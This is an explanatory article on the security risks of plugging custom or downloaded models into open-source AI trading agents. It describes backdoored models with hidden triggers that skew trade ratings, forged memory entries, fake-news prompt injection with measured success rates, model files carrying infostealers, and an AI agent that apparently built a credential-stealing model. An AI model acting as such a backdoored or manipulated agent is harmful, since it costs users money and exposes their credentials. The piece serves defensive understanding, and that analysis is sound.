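# Security risks of plugging custom models into open-source AI investment agents

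## What does it mean to use your own model in an investment agent?

An investment agent is a program that uses a large language model to study a company or market, propose trades and sometimes place them. Several are open source, so anyone can download, run and change their code. TradingAgents, from the research group Tauric Research, imitates the departments of a trading firm. AI Hedge Fund runs simulated investors on past prices or with pretend money. NOFX connects to the user's exchange accounts and can trade there continuously.

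All three let the user choose the language model, and TradingAgents also accepts custom models, meaning ones its makers never listed. Model hubs, which are public download sites such as Hugging Face, offer many of these, some advertised as specially trained for finance. The security problem arises because the model sits between the market data and the trade. A bad model might put malicious software on the computer that loads it. It might also give sound advice for months, until a hidden condition makes it favour somebody else's position.

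People already trade real money through AI agents. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) cite a figure from Robinhood, a US broker, showing more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. They also report that the most widely used academic design has over 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Neither number shows how many people use their own model.

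A language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next fragment, picking one, appending it and repeating the process. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Even a small model has several billion of them. No one can yet tell in general, by inspecting the weights, what the model will do with a given input.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It costs a small fraction of the original training, so a single person can publish a specialised model. Training an adapter costs even less. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large table of weights W unchanged and learns two thin tables, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and thin tables 8 numbers wide, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

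On its own, a model only returns text. The agent framework is the software around it. The framework gives the model a role, data, memory and tools, runs the searches or calculations specified in the model's text, feeds the results back to the model and passes on the final output. Wang and Saxena adopt an existing definition of a financial agent as an autonomous system that applies a language model's reasoning to tasks such as market prediction, portfolio optimization and risk assessment.

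### One stock through TradingAgents

In the example on Tauric Research's *TradingAgents* project page, the user enters Nvidia's ticker symbol and the date 10 May 2024, and the program returns a decision. The paper *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in between.

The process begins with four analysts, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. The fundamentals analyst reads Nvidia's financial statements, earnings reports and insider transactions. The sentiment analyst covers social media, the news analyst covers press reports and government announcements, and the technical analyst computes indicators from past prices and volumes. Each writes a report to a shared record.

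Two researcher agents then debate the reports for a set number of rounds. The bull argues for buying and the bear argues against it. Another agent, called the research manager in current versions, reviews the debate and records which side won. The trader uses all this to propose buying, holding or selling, and gives reasons. Three risk debaters (aggressive, neutral and conservative) argue over the proposal, and the portfolio manager makes the final decision.

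That last answer is a rating on a five-point scale: Buy, Overweight, Hold, Underweight or Sell. Ordinary code then extracts the rating from the portfolio manager's text without using a model. According to Tauric Research's *Changelog* (2026), the program also stores each decision. On the next run for the same stock, it calculates the earlier decision's return relative to a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and gives the portfolio manager a one-paragraph reflection on the result.

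The setting `deep_think_llm` selects the model for harder judgements, and `quick_think_llm` selects the model for everything else. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *TradingAgents v0.4.0*, the defaults in that version are OpenAI's gpt-5.6 and the lighter gpt-5.6-luna. Sources differ on which agents use which model. Xiao and colleagues assign deep-thinking models to analysts, researchers and traders. In the copy of the code that GitHub user mai0313 documents in *Setup*, the deep model handles only two steps, the research manager and the final risk judge (the older name for the portfolio manager). The quick model handles the other ten: four analysts, two researchers, the trader and three risk debaters. This copy reflects an older version of the program, since it still contains a memory component that Tauric Research removed in April 2026. To be certain, users have to check the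 code of the version they installed.

The division matters to anyone who replaces only one of the two models. In mai0313's layout, a new deep model issues both verdicts, while a new quick model writes every report and argument on which those verdicts are based. If one custom model is used in both settings, the bull, bear, trader and judge all run on the same weights with different instructions.

The run ends with a rating, which something else has to turn into an order. Wang and Saxena audited seven released academic designs and found no order-execution path in any of them. Users who want automatic trading have to add one or choose a framework that includes it.

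### Three ways to put in another model

The simplest way to use a different model is to choose another hosted provider from the framework's list. These companies keep the model's weights on their own machines and answer requests over the internet for a fee. The user pastes in an API key, a password tied to a paying account. TradingAgents supported only OpenAI when it started in June 2025. Tauric Research added Google, Anthropic, xAI, OpenRouter and Ollama in February 2026, then DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in April. OpenRouter is a broker that forwards requests to models from many companies.

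Ollama works differently. It is a program that downloads model files and runs them on the user's own hardware. Olares' *Analyze financial markets with TradingAgents*, a guide from the maker of a self-hosting platform, takes the reader through the whole procedure:

1. Download a model. One of the guide's examples is llama3.1:8b, a version of Meta's Llama with eight billion weights.
2. Copy the address of the Ollama server into a setting called `OLLAMA_BASE_URL`.
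3. Start TradingAgents and choose Ollama as the provider.
4. Pick a model for the quick engine and one for the deep engine. If the name is missing from the menu, select "Custom model ID" and type it in.

At no point does the procedure ask where the file came from.

Users can connect the widest range of models through an endpoint, the network address at which a model answers requests. Many services have copied the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions service, which takes a model name and a list of messages and returns text or a request to use a tool. TanStack's *OpenAI-Compatible Adapter*, the documentation of a programming library, lists DeepSeek, Together and Perplexity among the hosted services that accept this format, and LM Studio, Ollama and vLLM among the programs that serve local models. Software written for one of them can usually work with another if the user changes the address and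 model name. In TradingAgents, the address is set in a configuration value called `backend_url`. Since April 2026 this value has been empty by default, so each provider's client sends requests to that provider's own address unless the user enters a different one.

The framework identifies a model by an address and a name, whether the model is a file on the user's computer or runs on a stranger's server. Even `OLLAMA_BASE_URL` can point to another machine. A user who has the file can examine it, keep a copy and be sure that the weights stay the same. With only an address, the user sees nothing but the model's answers, and the server's operator can replace the weights or add instructions before the user's text without telling anyone.

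### What the frameworks check

TradingAgents checks a few things about a model. NewReleases' *TradingAgents v0.2.3* lists warnings for model names that are not in a catalogue of known models. These warnings catch typing errors, but they cannot distinguish a trustworthy custom model from an untrustworthy one, because neither is in the catalogue. Whoever runs a server also decides which weights it uses for each model name.

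The remaining checks concern the format of the answers. The research manager, the trader and the portfolio manager must answer in a fixed structure, and Tauric Research supplies a small script that contributors can use to test whether a provider supports this. Since version 0.4.0, the code labels a final rating it cannot parse as REVIEW, whereas earlier versions turned it into a tradeable Hold. This is a sensible fix because a garbled answer no longer passes for a recommendation. But a manipulated model that returns a correctly formatted "Overweight" still passes all of these checks. Neither the changelog nor the release notes describe any check of who made a model or how it behaves.

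AI Hedge Fund has narrowed its model options over time. An earlier README described an option to run it on local models through Ollama, and older copies of the code with that option are still in circulation. The package page for version 2.5.0 lists seven hosted providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and mentions neither local models nor custom addresses. The page also states that the system makes no actual trades, so a bad model could mislead a person who copies its decisions but could not spend the money itself.

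NOFX is nearly the reverse. The user picks a model in a configuration screen, and the README points to Claw402, a service that sells access to multiple models for payment in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. The README doesn't describe a field for an arbitrary endpoint or any vetting of the models on offer. However, the model's answer has much greater consequences than in the other two. In Frontier mode, the user approves each order, while in Autopilot, the program places live orders for as long as it runs. NOFX keeps wallet keys and exchange credentials out of the text it sends to the model, so a bad model cannot simply repeat them to someone else, but it can still propose a bad trade.

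Other projects let users choose their own model and trade live. ValueCell, for example, accepts OpenAI-compatible models and sends live orders to the exchanges OKX and Binance, with what its makers call built-in guardrails.

### What arrives with a downloaded model

A downloaded model is a folder, or a single file that packs the contents of a folder together. It usually holds these parts:

- The weights, which make up nearly all of the volume. Eight billion weights at two bytes each fill 16 gigabytes. Compression to four bits each, common for home use, brings that down to about 4.
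- A configuration file, which records the model's architecture and often some default settings, such as how much randomness to allow in the choice of words.
- A tokenizer, which cuts text into fragments and replaces each with a number, since the model computes only with numbers.
- A chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. It marks where the instructions end and the user's message begins.
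- Sometimes ordinary program code, for designs that the loading software does not yet support. This code runs on the user's computer.

An adapter is much smaller than a full model and does nothing until the user combines it with the base model it was trained for.

A finance-tuned package therefore tends to contain work by several developers. Fin-R1, a model from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, is one example. *RealFin* (2026), a test of how well language models reason about finance, describes it as a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and notes that it inherits Qwen2.5's chat template. Anyone who uploads a new copy of such a model can change one part, such as the template, without changing the weights.

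Model hubs also show a model card, a page where the publisher describes how the model was trained and reports its test scores.

### Finance-tuned models and why people want them

The methods for adapting a model to finance are public, and they use datasets small enough for an individual to assemble. Xiao and colleagues report in their survey of the field that researchers made FinGPT, one of the early open projects, by applying LoRA to existing models such as LLaMA and ChatGLM, with about 50,000 finance-specific samples. A related model, Instruct-FinGPT, needed 10,000 examples from financial sentiment datasets.

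The newer models use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Whoever writes the scoring rule therefore decides what counts as a good answer. *Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to financial reasoning, and *Trading-R1* (2025) applies it to trading. Fin-R1 uses a variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model answers the same question several times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average.

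Publishers advertise the resulting models with benchmark scores, and the gains can look very large. On questions from the Chinese accountancy examination, *RealFin* reports a score of 73.14% for Fin-R1, against a baseline of 7.57%. The baseline may be low partly because answers were not in the required format, a problem that training also fixes. The examination also does not test whether a model can pick stocks. Xiao and colleagues found mixed results in earlier studies. Fine-tuned models classified financial text better than their own base versions, but on tasks that require writing they did about as well as GPT-4, a general model from 2023, or slightly worse.

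Claims about trading profits need at least as much caution. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a recent benchmarking study that found that some financial work tested models over short periods when the market was rising, or let test data leak into the training data. A model trained on the prices it is supposed to predict will look very accurate when tested on them. Finance-tuned models may still be useful, but a buyer cannot infer much about future returns from the number on the model card.

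Besides skill, a custom model can offer lower costs and more privacy. A single run on one stock passes through a dozen model-driven steps, several of them more than once, and Tauric Research recommended cheaper models for testing because the framework "makes lots of API calls". A local model has no fee per call, though the user still pays for hardware and electricity. In *AI TradingAgents*, the machine-learning engineer Luo presents Ollama as a way to reduce cost and protect data. With a local model, the prompts, which may reveal what a person owns and plans to buy, stay on that person's machine. This privacy is lost if the custom model is somebody else's endpoint. Xiao and colleagues, who designed TradingAgents, name finance-tuned models among the replacements that their framework can take.

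Suppose a user of TradingAgents finds a model with 8 billion parameters (another word for weights) on a model hub. The publisher's account has no history and no real name. According to the model card, the publisher fine-tuned a well-known open model on financial decisions, and the result scores higher on a finance benchmark than general models many times its size. The card gives no training data and no way to reproduce the score. The compressed file fits on an ordinary gaming computer. The user loads it into Ollama, enters its name under "Custom model ID" for both the quick and the deep engine, and runs an analysis of Nvidia. A few minutes later the program prints four analyst reports, a debate and a rating of Overweight, and the reasoning reads well.

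## What could a bad model do inside the agent, and who would gain?

The Overweight rating at the end of that Nvidia run is only text, and whether it can hurt the user depends on what the agent framework does with it. Some frameworks show the model's text to a person as a recommendation. Others also treat parts of it as requests to use a tool or as program code to run. Some let the model reach credentials, the passwords and keys that open a brokerage account or a crypto wallet. A model can have one of these three powers without the others.

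### Shaping the recommendation

In every framework, the model writes the recommendations, so a bad model can skew them. A custom model used for both LLM settings in TradingAgents writes everything from the analysts' reports to the verdict, including the three risk debaters' objections. It can leave a weak quarter out of the fundamentals report and give the bull researcher the stronger argument, so that every page the user reads supports the rating.

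A false claim can also survive from one run to the next. Wang and Saxena found that TradingAgents appends the model's text to its log of past decisions, and that the model can reproduce the marker that separates entries. Such text can forge an earlier decision and the lesson supposedly learned from it, and later runs read both as real. Wang and Saxena are concerned with text that an outsider plants in the news, but a bad model could write the forged entry on its own. If the user later switched to a sound model, that model would read the same false entry.

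Making a position slightly larger is enough to manipulate a trade, and is harder to spot than turning a Sell into a Buy. Options, which are contracts to buy or sell a stock at a fixed price until a fixed date, leave even more room for manipulation. Besides its size, a stock order contains one decision, whether to buy or sell. Wang and Saxena count five in an options order: the direction, the fixed price, the expiry date, the expected volatility that determines what the buyer pays, and the set of contracts that make up the trade. The last four can be wrong even if the direction is right.

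In their example, a trader sells a contract that may oblige them to buy a stock at $100, and buys a second one that lets them sell it at $95. The pair brings in $1 a share and can lose at most $400 for 100 shares. Without the second contract, the possible loss is $9,900. A user who only checks whether the agent was right to be optimistic about the stock would not notice that the second contract was missing. The example is hypothetical, but Robinhood announced in July 2026 that all its US customers can let an agent trade options.

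### Running code and reaching credentials

The evidence on the other two powers comes mostly from the same researchers' audit of released code. Wang and Saxena rate 15 academic trading designs with a checklist called FARSIGHT. Seven have an official code release: FinMem, StockAgent, FinAgent, FinRobot, QuantAgent, TradingAgents and ContestTrade. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, examined each release three times and had to give a file and line for every finding. A separate, conventional pattern search covered order submission, code execution and risk limits, and another reading of the cited lines settled disagreements.

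The three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings, which is decent agreement, but the auditing model had seen the researchers' own ratings of the papers, and this may have biased its answers towards them. The audit also examined the code without running it.

Two of the seven releases run model-written code directly on the user's machine. ContestTrade's default stock-selection tool extracts Python code from the model's reply and runs it inside the framework's own process. FinRobot's default assistants run the model's code without human approval and without a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer. Wang and Saxena warn that a planted headline could lead an honest model to write harmful code. A bad model could write such code without that prompting, and the code could read any file the user's account can read, including stored keys.

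The audit also found exposed credentials. When one of FinRobot's data tools fails to download a company filing, it sends the model the full error text, including the user's access token. FinAgent prints its market-data key to the program's output, so the key may end up in a log file.

The risk from a secret in the prompt depends on where the model runs. A model file on the user's own computer can send the secret elsewhere only if the framework gives it a tool with internet access or runs its code with such access. If the agent uses an endpoint, the server's operator receives the secret with the prompt.

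None of the seven releases enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. A stop-loss is an order to sell once the price falls to a set level, and a position limit caps how much of an asset the account may hold. The auditors found stop-loss values in only two places, a TradingAgents field that the model fills in and a FinAgent strategy that the program never calls. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the release contains neither.

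None of the seven releases can place orders, so the missing limits do no harm until someone connects one of them to a broker. Anyone who does that also has to write the limits. Wang and Saxena describe people on X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu who already trade real money with agents they built by prompting a coding assistant, often with very little programming experience. Some of them would probably not notice that the limits are missing.

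### Agents that already trade

Other systems come with the connection in place. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in automated commerce, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. An agent at level 0 only advises. At level 1 it carries out types of transaction that a human has approved in advance, within strict limits. At level 2 it acts independently within a policy, and a human reviews the results from time to time. At level 3 a human sets only the goals and broad constraints.

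TradingAgents belongs at level 0. NOFX in Frontier mode is near the bottom of the scale because the user approves every order, while its Autopilot mode belongs at level 2 or 3. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that Robinhood customers can connect third-party agents to their accounts, and that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed. Exposure is greatest in frameworks such as OpenClaw, where the model may directly control the private keys of a crypto wallet, according to Mao and colleagues. Whoever controls those keys can empty the wallet, and completed transfers can't be reversed.

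These agents rely partly on the model's own caution. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated environments, including replicas of PayPal and Robinhood, and attacked agents there with malicious instructions. About a quarter of the attacks succeeded even against Claude Code, the most resistant agent. Attacks succeeded less often in PayPal and other finance-related environments, where agents often ignored even obvious planted instructions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the sensitive setting. Their tests used ordinary models, which had presumably learned such caution in training. A user who installs a custom model depends instead on whatever caution that model has.

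### What happens to the portfolio

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much damage follows when one part of a trading agent goes wrong. The researchers replayed the month of October for about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index, starting each agent with $5,000 in cash. They introduced one disturbance at a time to compare each run with an otherwise identical clean one.

The researchers tested two designs. Adaptive agents choose their own tools and next steps. Fixed-pipeline agents, which they call procedural, always go through the same stages of analysis, decision and execution, as NOFX and ValueCell do. The table shows the total return for the month, first without and then with the disturbance.

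| Disturbance | Adaptive agent | Fixed-pipeline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with key signals reversed | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
| False trades added to the agent's records | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| False report of current holdings | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |
| Fake news, compared with real news | 11.59% → 5.26% | clean figure not given → 5.83% |

The reversed instructions come closest to what a bad model might do, because they corrupt the agent's judgement but leave the data and trading code alone. The adaptive agent went from 47 trades to 391 and at one point had nearly all its money in a single stock. The fixed pipeline barely changed. Its loss of 0.34 percentage points is $17 on a $5,000 account, too little for a user to notice.

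The 61% loss has a different cause. The pipeline kept receiving a report that it still held a stock, so it kept selling. Because the test allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares), it built up an ever larger bet against a rising market. A custom model cannot normally alter the holdings that the framework's code reports, but the result still shows how much a simple pipeline can lose when no outside code stops its trading.

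A user who looks only at returns can also mistake a faulty agent for a better one. Over the month, the adaptive agent earned more when it was falsely told that it held none of a stock, because it kept buying as the price rose. But it also took more risk, holding up to 63% of its portfolio in one stock, compared with 39% in the clean run.

These figures call for caution because the test lasted only one month, the simulation left out fees and slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price paid), and the tables give a single result per condition. The clean fixed-pipeline return differs between two of the tables, at 0.91% and 0.99%, so effects of a few tenths of a percentage point are weak evidence. The adaptive agent's fall in return from 7.81% to 0.89% is harder to attribute to chance, and fees on 391 trades would have made it worse.

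Wang and Saxena list model poisoning among the direct attacks on trading agents, and Yan and colleagues list model backdoors among the risks to an agent's strategy. But neither team reports testing a poisoned model. Their experiments give ordinary models false news, altered instructions or false records, so they do not measure how often a poisoned model would succeed in a real trading agent.

### Who would gain

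A model maker profits from a user's loss only if the money reaches the maker, and the possible motives differ mainly in how it gets there.

A model's maker can buy an asset, have the model recommend it to everyone who uses the model, and sell to them after their purchases push the price up. A trigger such as a date or a company name helps by making many copies of the model change their advice at the same time. Wang and Saxena note that trading agents differ from most other software targets because an attacker who has already taken a position profits directly from a manipulated decision. In a thinly traded options contract, the attacker can also take the other side of the agent's order and collect what the agent loses.

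Promoting a minor cryptocurrency is a slower way to profit. Anyone who issued the coin or holds a large amount of it benefits from any steady increase in demand. A constant bias toward the coin in the model is enough to create that demand, so the attack doesn't need a trigger or a set date.

An attacker can also use a bad model for sabotage, which requires no trading position. For example, a competitor might want a framework's users to lose money and blame the framework. Sabotage is technically the easiest goal, since any loss will do, but it brings in no direct income.

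Theft needs access to code or credentials, but it works with a single victim and doesn't depend on the market.

### How much trading ahead could earn

The profit from trading ahead depends on how far the followers move the price. Traders and researchers often estimate this with the square-root rule:

price impact = daily volatility × √(order value / daily volume)

Suppose 1,000 users of a bad model each buy $500 of a small stock whose price typically moves 5% in a day (its daily volatility) and whose shares trade $2 million a day (its daily volume). Together they buy $500,000, a quarter of a normal day's trading. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so the price rises by about half the daily volatility, or 2.5%. If the model's maker bought $200,000 of the stock beforehand, the gross gain is about $5,000.

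Trading costs take up much of that, because the maker's own orders also move the price. By the same rule, buying $200,000 pushes the price up by about 1.6%. The maker's average purchase price is above the starting price by roughly two thirds of that rise, which costs about $2,100. Selling costs about the same again, leaving roughly $800 before fees.

The next table keeps the stock and the $200,000 position the same and changes only the number of followers.

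| Users who buy | Their combined order | Price rise | Gross gain | After the maker's own price impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5,000 | 0.25% | $500 | −$3,700 |
| 100 | $50,000 | 0.8% | $1,600 | −$2,600 |
| 1,000 | $500,000 | 2.5% | $5,000 | +$800 |
| 4,000 | $2,000,000 | 5% | $10,000 | +$5,800 |

Under these assumptions the maker needs about 700 buyers to break even. A smaller position would lower that number and can earn slightly more with 1,000 buyers. For example, a $100,000 position would earn about $1,000 after the maker's own price impact. No position earns much more than that from 1,000 buyers, and with 100 buyers the best position earns only about $30. Choosing a famous company doesn't help. In a stock with 2% volatility and $20 billion of daily volume, the same $500,000 would move the price by about 0.01%, and the maker's gross gain would be $20.

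The rule approximates the average effect of large orders that an investor splits up over hours, so it fits this case only if the followers' purchases arrive within about a day and act like one such order. The formula also assumes a multiplier of 1, but the true value varies between markets. On any single day, ordinary news can easily outweigh a 2.5% effect. The price also tends to fall back once the buying stops, so the maker has to sell before it does. The estimate of the maker's costs assumes that the effect of the first purchase has faded before the followers arrive. Different assumptions would change the dollar amounts considerably, but a handful of followers would still earn the maker almost nothing.

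Getting 1,000 buyers would also take far more than 1,000 downloads. In TradingAgents, the model can only rate the stock the user enters. If one user in 100 analysed the small stock the model's maker is targeting on the right day, and half of those followed the advice, the maker would need 200,000 users to get 1,000 buyers. That is more than the roughly 150,000 agentic accounts reported across Robinhood.

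The model's maker is more likely to profit from trading ahead when the model chooses the assets itself, as with ContestTrade's stock-selection tool, and more likely still when the agent places orders without asking for approval. Every copy of the model could then pick the same stock on the same day. The danger from trading ahead therefore depends more on how many automated accounts use the model than on how well someone has hidden the manipulation.

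### Are there easier ways to do this?

A poisoned model is arguably a lot of work for a small return. The maker has to train it, publish it, persuade strangers to use it and then wait. A thief who gets the keys to one $5,000 account makes as much as the gross gain from 1,000 followers and takes no market risk.

Fake news also looks easier, since the attacker in Wang and Saxena's study of false headlines needs only a public account to post from. Their test agent is a short program that uses GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, to trade 15 US stocks. Across roughly 10,000 decisions, fabricated news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for planted instructions. Two templates of about 30 words each worked on all 15 stocks. On average, an injection led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power in the direction the attacker chose.

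Newer models are also vulnerable. In the FARSIGHT study, Wang and Saxena gave three current models an unsourced report that a company was under investigation. Two of them sold in every case and the third, gpt-5.6-luna, in 77% of cases, usually the whole position. An attacker who can do this with a single post reaches users of many models without getting anyone to download anything.

The sceptic is right about cost, but the success of fake news depends on the headline's wording and the agent's design. When the researchers removed a named source or a word such as "BREAKING" from a headline that had always worked, its success rate fell to zero, although the claim was the same. Fake news succeeded 74% of the time when several agents debated as equals, and 9% when they worked in a hierarchy. Where the attack failed, the agent making the final trade had blocked it, so the user loses this protection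 if that agent runs on a bad model.

A false headline is also public, and the company can deny it within hours. A bad model stays on the user's computer and is used in every later decision. It can give good advice for months, and the losses it causes can look like bad luck. Wang and Saxena note that the effects of false entries in an agent's memory resemble ordinary market noise, and the same is true of a slight bias in a model's weights.

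Such losses are hard to detect. Suppose a portfolio's yearly return typically varies by 20 percentage points around its average, and a bad model costs the user 10 points a year. After T years, the uncertainty in the average return is 20/√T points. The loss takes 16 years to reach twice this uncertainty, a common minimum for statistical evidence. A loss of 2 points a year takes 400 years. Comparing the results with a suitable index helps, because much of the variation is common to both. If the difference from the index varies by 10 points a year, the larger loss reaches that minimum after four years and the smaller one after 100.

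Persistence protects an attacker from discovery, but to profit, the attacker still needs a large following, a position in the right asset or a place on the other side of the trade. An unknown publisher with a few dozen downloads starts with none of these. Theft is the more realistic plan for such a publisher, and the same download can serve that purpose if its files can run code on the computer that loads them.

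## Can a model file attack the computer that loads it?

Weights cannot attack a computer by themselves, because the computer only does arithmetic with them. But a model download can also contain program code, and one common file format mixes code with weights. Whether that code runs depends on the format, the software that opens it and the instructions the user follows.

### How opening a model can run a program

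The oldest way for a model file to attack a computer is through pickle, Python's built-in format for saving and restoring objects. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call a Python function. These steps normally rebuild the model's tables of weights, but an attacker can include one that runs a program of their choice while the model is still loading. Hugging Face warns about this risk in its documentation, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*, a news report about two malicious pickle models.

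PyTorch, the library behind most open language models, long used pickle for its weight files. Since version 2.6, its default setting loads only weights and a few harmless kinds of object. People are still exposed if they run an older version or turn the setting off because a model won't load.

A publisher can also supply Python files alongside the weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, supports a fixed set of model designs. For any other design, the configuration file can point to code in the model's folder on the hub. Transformers runs this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The code then has the same access to the computer as the user's programs, and it runs before the library reads any weights.

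The option doesn't check whether the code is trustworthy, despite its name. Tens of thousands of repositories contain custom code, so a request to turn the option on doesn't suggest malice. The publisher can also replace harmless code with harmful code later, and users who haven't specified an exact version to download will get the new code.

Custom code can also do harm after loading. If a user fine-tunes the model on private records, such as several years of their own trades, the publisher's code runs in the process that reads those records and can copy them. If that code can reach the internet, it can send the records out even when the user trains the model on their own hardware.

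The crudest method is to put instructions on the model's page for the user to run a malicious installation script. The script is an ordinary program that the user starts, so a safe file format for the model doesn't prevent the attack.

In the Nvidia example, Ollama loads a compressed model file without running code from the repository, so the user avoids pickle and custom Python code. The user would still be at risk if they ran a script that the model page described as a necessary first step.

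### What safetensors and GGUF keep out

Hugging Face introduced the safetensors format to replace pickle. A safetensors file has a short header, which lists the name, shape and position of each table of numbers (a tensor), followed by the numbers. The format can't store instructions to call functions. As Düzgün explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), the loader also rejects a file if the listed tensors don't fill the space after the header exactly, so nobody can attach a program to the end.

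GGUF is the usual format for compressed models on home computers, and Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp all read it. A single GGUF file holds a header, a table of settings (including the tokenizer and chat template), a list of tensors and the weights. Loading the file runs no Python code, but GGUF is less strict than safetensors about file length. The loading software reads the parts listed in the header and ignores anything after the last tensor, so an attacker can append a complete Windows program and the model will load and answer as before.

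Those extra bytes do nothing until another program extracts and runs them. The same is true of malware hidden in the weights. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 study whose researchers hid malware in the least significant digits of the weights, where changes hardly affect the model's answers. A safetensors file could also hold malware this way, since all its tensors would still have the right size.

The chat template needs more attention because it is a program, and the software runs it before every answer. Templates are written in Jinja, a small language for assembling text. According to Düzgün, llama.cpp and similar software run the template in a restricted engine that doesn't use Python, so a template can change what the model reads but cannot access the operating system. Some other servers run templates in ordinary Jinja without a sandbox, where a malicious template may be able to run code.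 Such attacks seem to have been rare in practice. A README reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, describes an earlier check of more than 116,000 GGUF models. The check found one dangerous template, which a security researcher had published as a demonstration.

A safe format also doesn't verify who made the file. Hugging Face has run an automatic service that converts pickle models to safetensors. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary, reports that the security company HiddenLayer built a malicious model that let it impersonate this service. An attacker who did the same could have proposed changes to other people's models in the service's name. Even if the format worked as designed, the weights could have come from anyone.

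A programming error in the software that reads either format could let a deliberately malformed file run code, which is a reason to keep Ollama or llama.cpp up to date. Neither format limits what happens to the model's answers. Some agent frameworks, such as FinRobot, run code that the model writes, so a valid safetensors file could still lead to malicious code running on the user's computer.

### The fake Privacy Filter

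In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). A copy soon appeared on Hugging Face under the account Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's original investigation, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), dates the discovery of malware in that repository to 7 May.

The attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. Their one change was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script first displayed fake training output to look like a normal model loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored elsewhere, the attackers could change what the script did without editing the repository. The attack worked only on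 Windows and failed silently on Linux and macOS.

The final program was an infostealer, malware that collects valuable data and sends it to an attacker. It took saved browser passwords and session cookies, which keep a person logged in to a website. A thief with a valid session cookie can often enter an account without the password or the second login code. The program also took screenshots and looked for cryptocurrency wallets, files containing wallet recovery phrases, and keys for logging in to other computers. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script to erase the computer, change every stored password and move their cryptocurrency to a wallet created on a clean device.

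The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names in one of two auto-generated patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer doesn't estimate how many people ran the script.

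HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories uploaded under another account on 24 April. Five had "GGUF" in their names. A person who had heard that GGUF files are safe to open could have picked one of these for that reason and then run the script.

### A credential stealer that called itself a tuned model

On 24 November 2026, the software security company JFrog reported that the files of a model named llama-3.2-1b-tuned contained a program for stealing credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's summary, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The attack combined custom Python files, pickle files and a chat template that tried to break out of its sandbox. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block the pickle files and the template, but the custom code still runs whenever the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true.

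The program copied environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a running program. Developers often store API keys there to keep them out of the code. The program then uploaded what it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that allows its machines to exchange data with Hugging Face might not notice such an upload.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built the model using ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing computer security by attacking it. The agent became the first victim when it tested the model on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload, and the program published the agent's OpenAI key and database password. The person directing the agent remains unknown. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning about it.

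Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories on the same day. Only two were models meant for victims. Nine tested how a loading program handles malformed files, and the other two were for receiving stolen data. Those two were empty when JFrog looked, so no victim is known. The case is better evidence that such models are easy to produce than that they have caused damage.

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

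In the largest of these searches, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and published the results the next day through a project called Malspark. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of them were GGUF repositories. Düzgün reported five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

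An account called Mir2k had published two of the five, both general-purpose models advertised as "uncensored". Each had a Windows program attached after the last tensor. The program gave the attacker remote control of the computer, stole browser passwords, looked for the cryptocurrency wallets Phantom and MetaMask, recorded keystrokes, and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. These details come from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), a summary of the same report.

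When Mir2k uploaded the models, their chat templates were clean, so the attached program had no way to start. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates with ones that made the model begin every answer with a command to extract and run the program. The user still had to copy that command into a system window. Many people would refuse, but many others paste commands from an AI model without understanding them.

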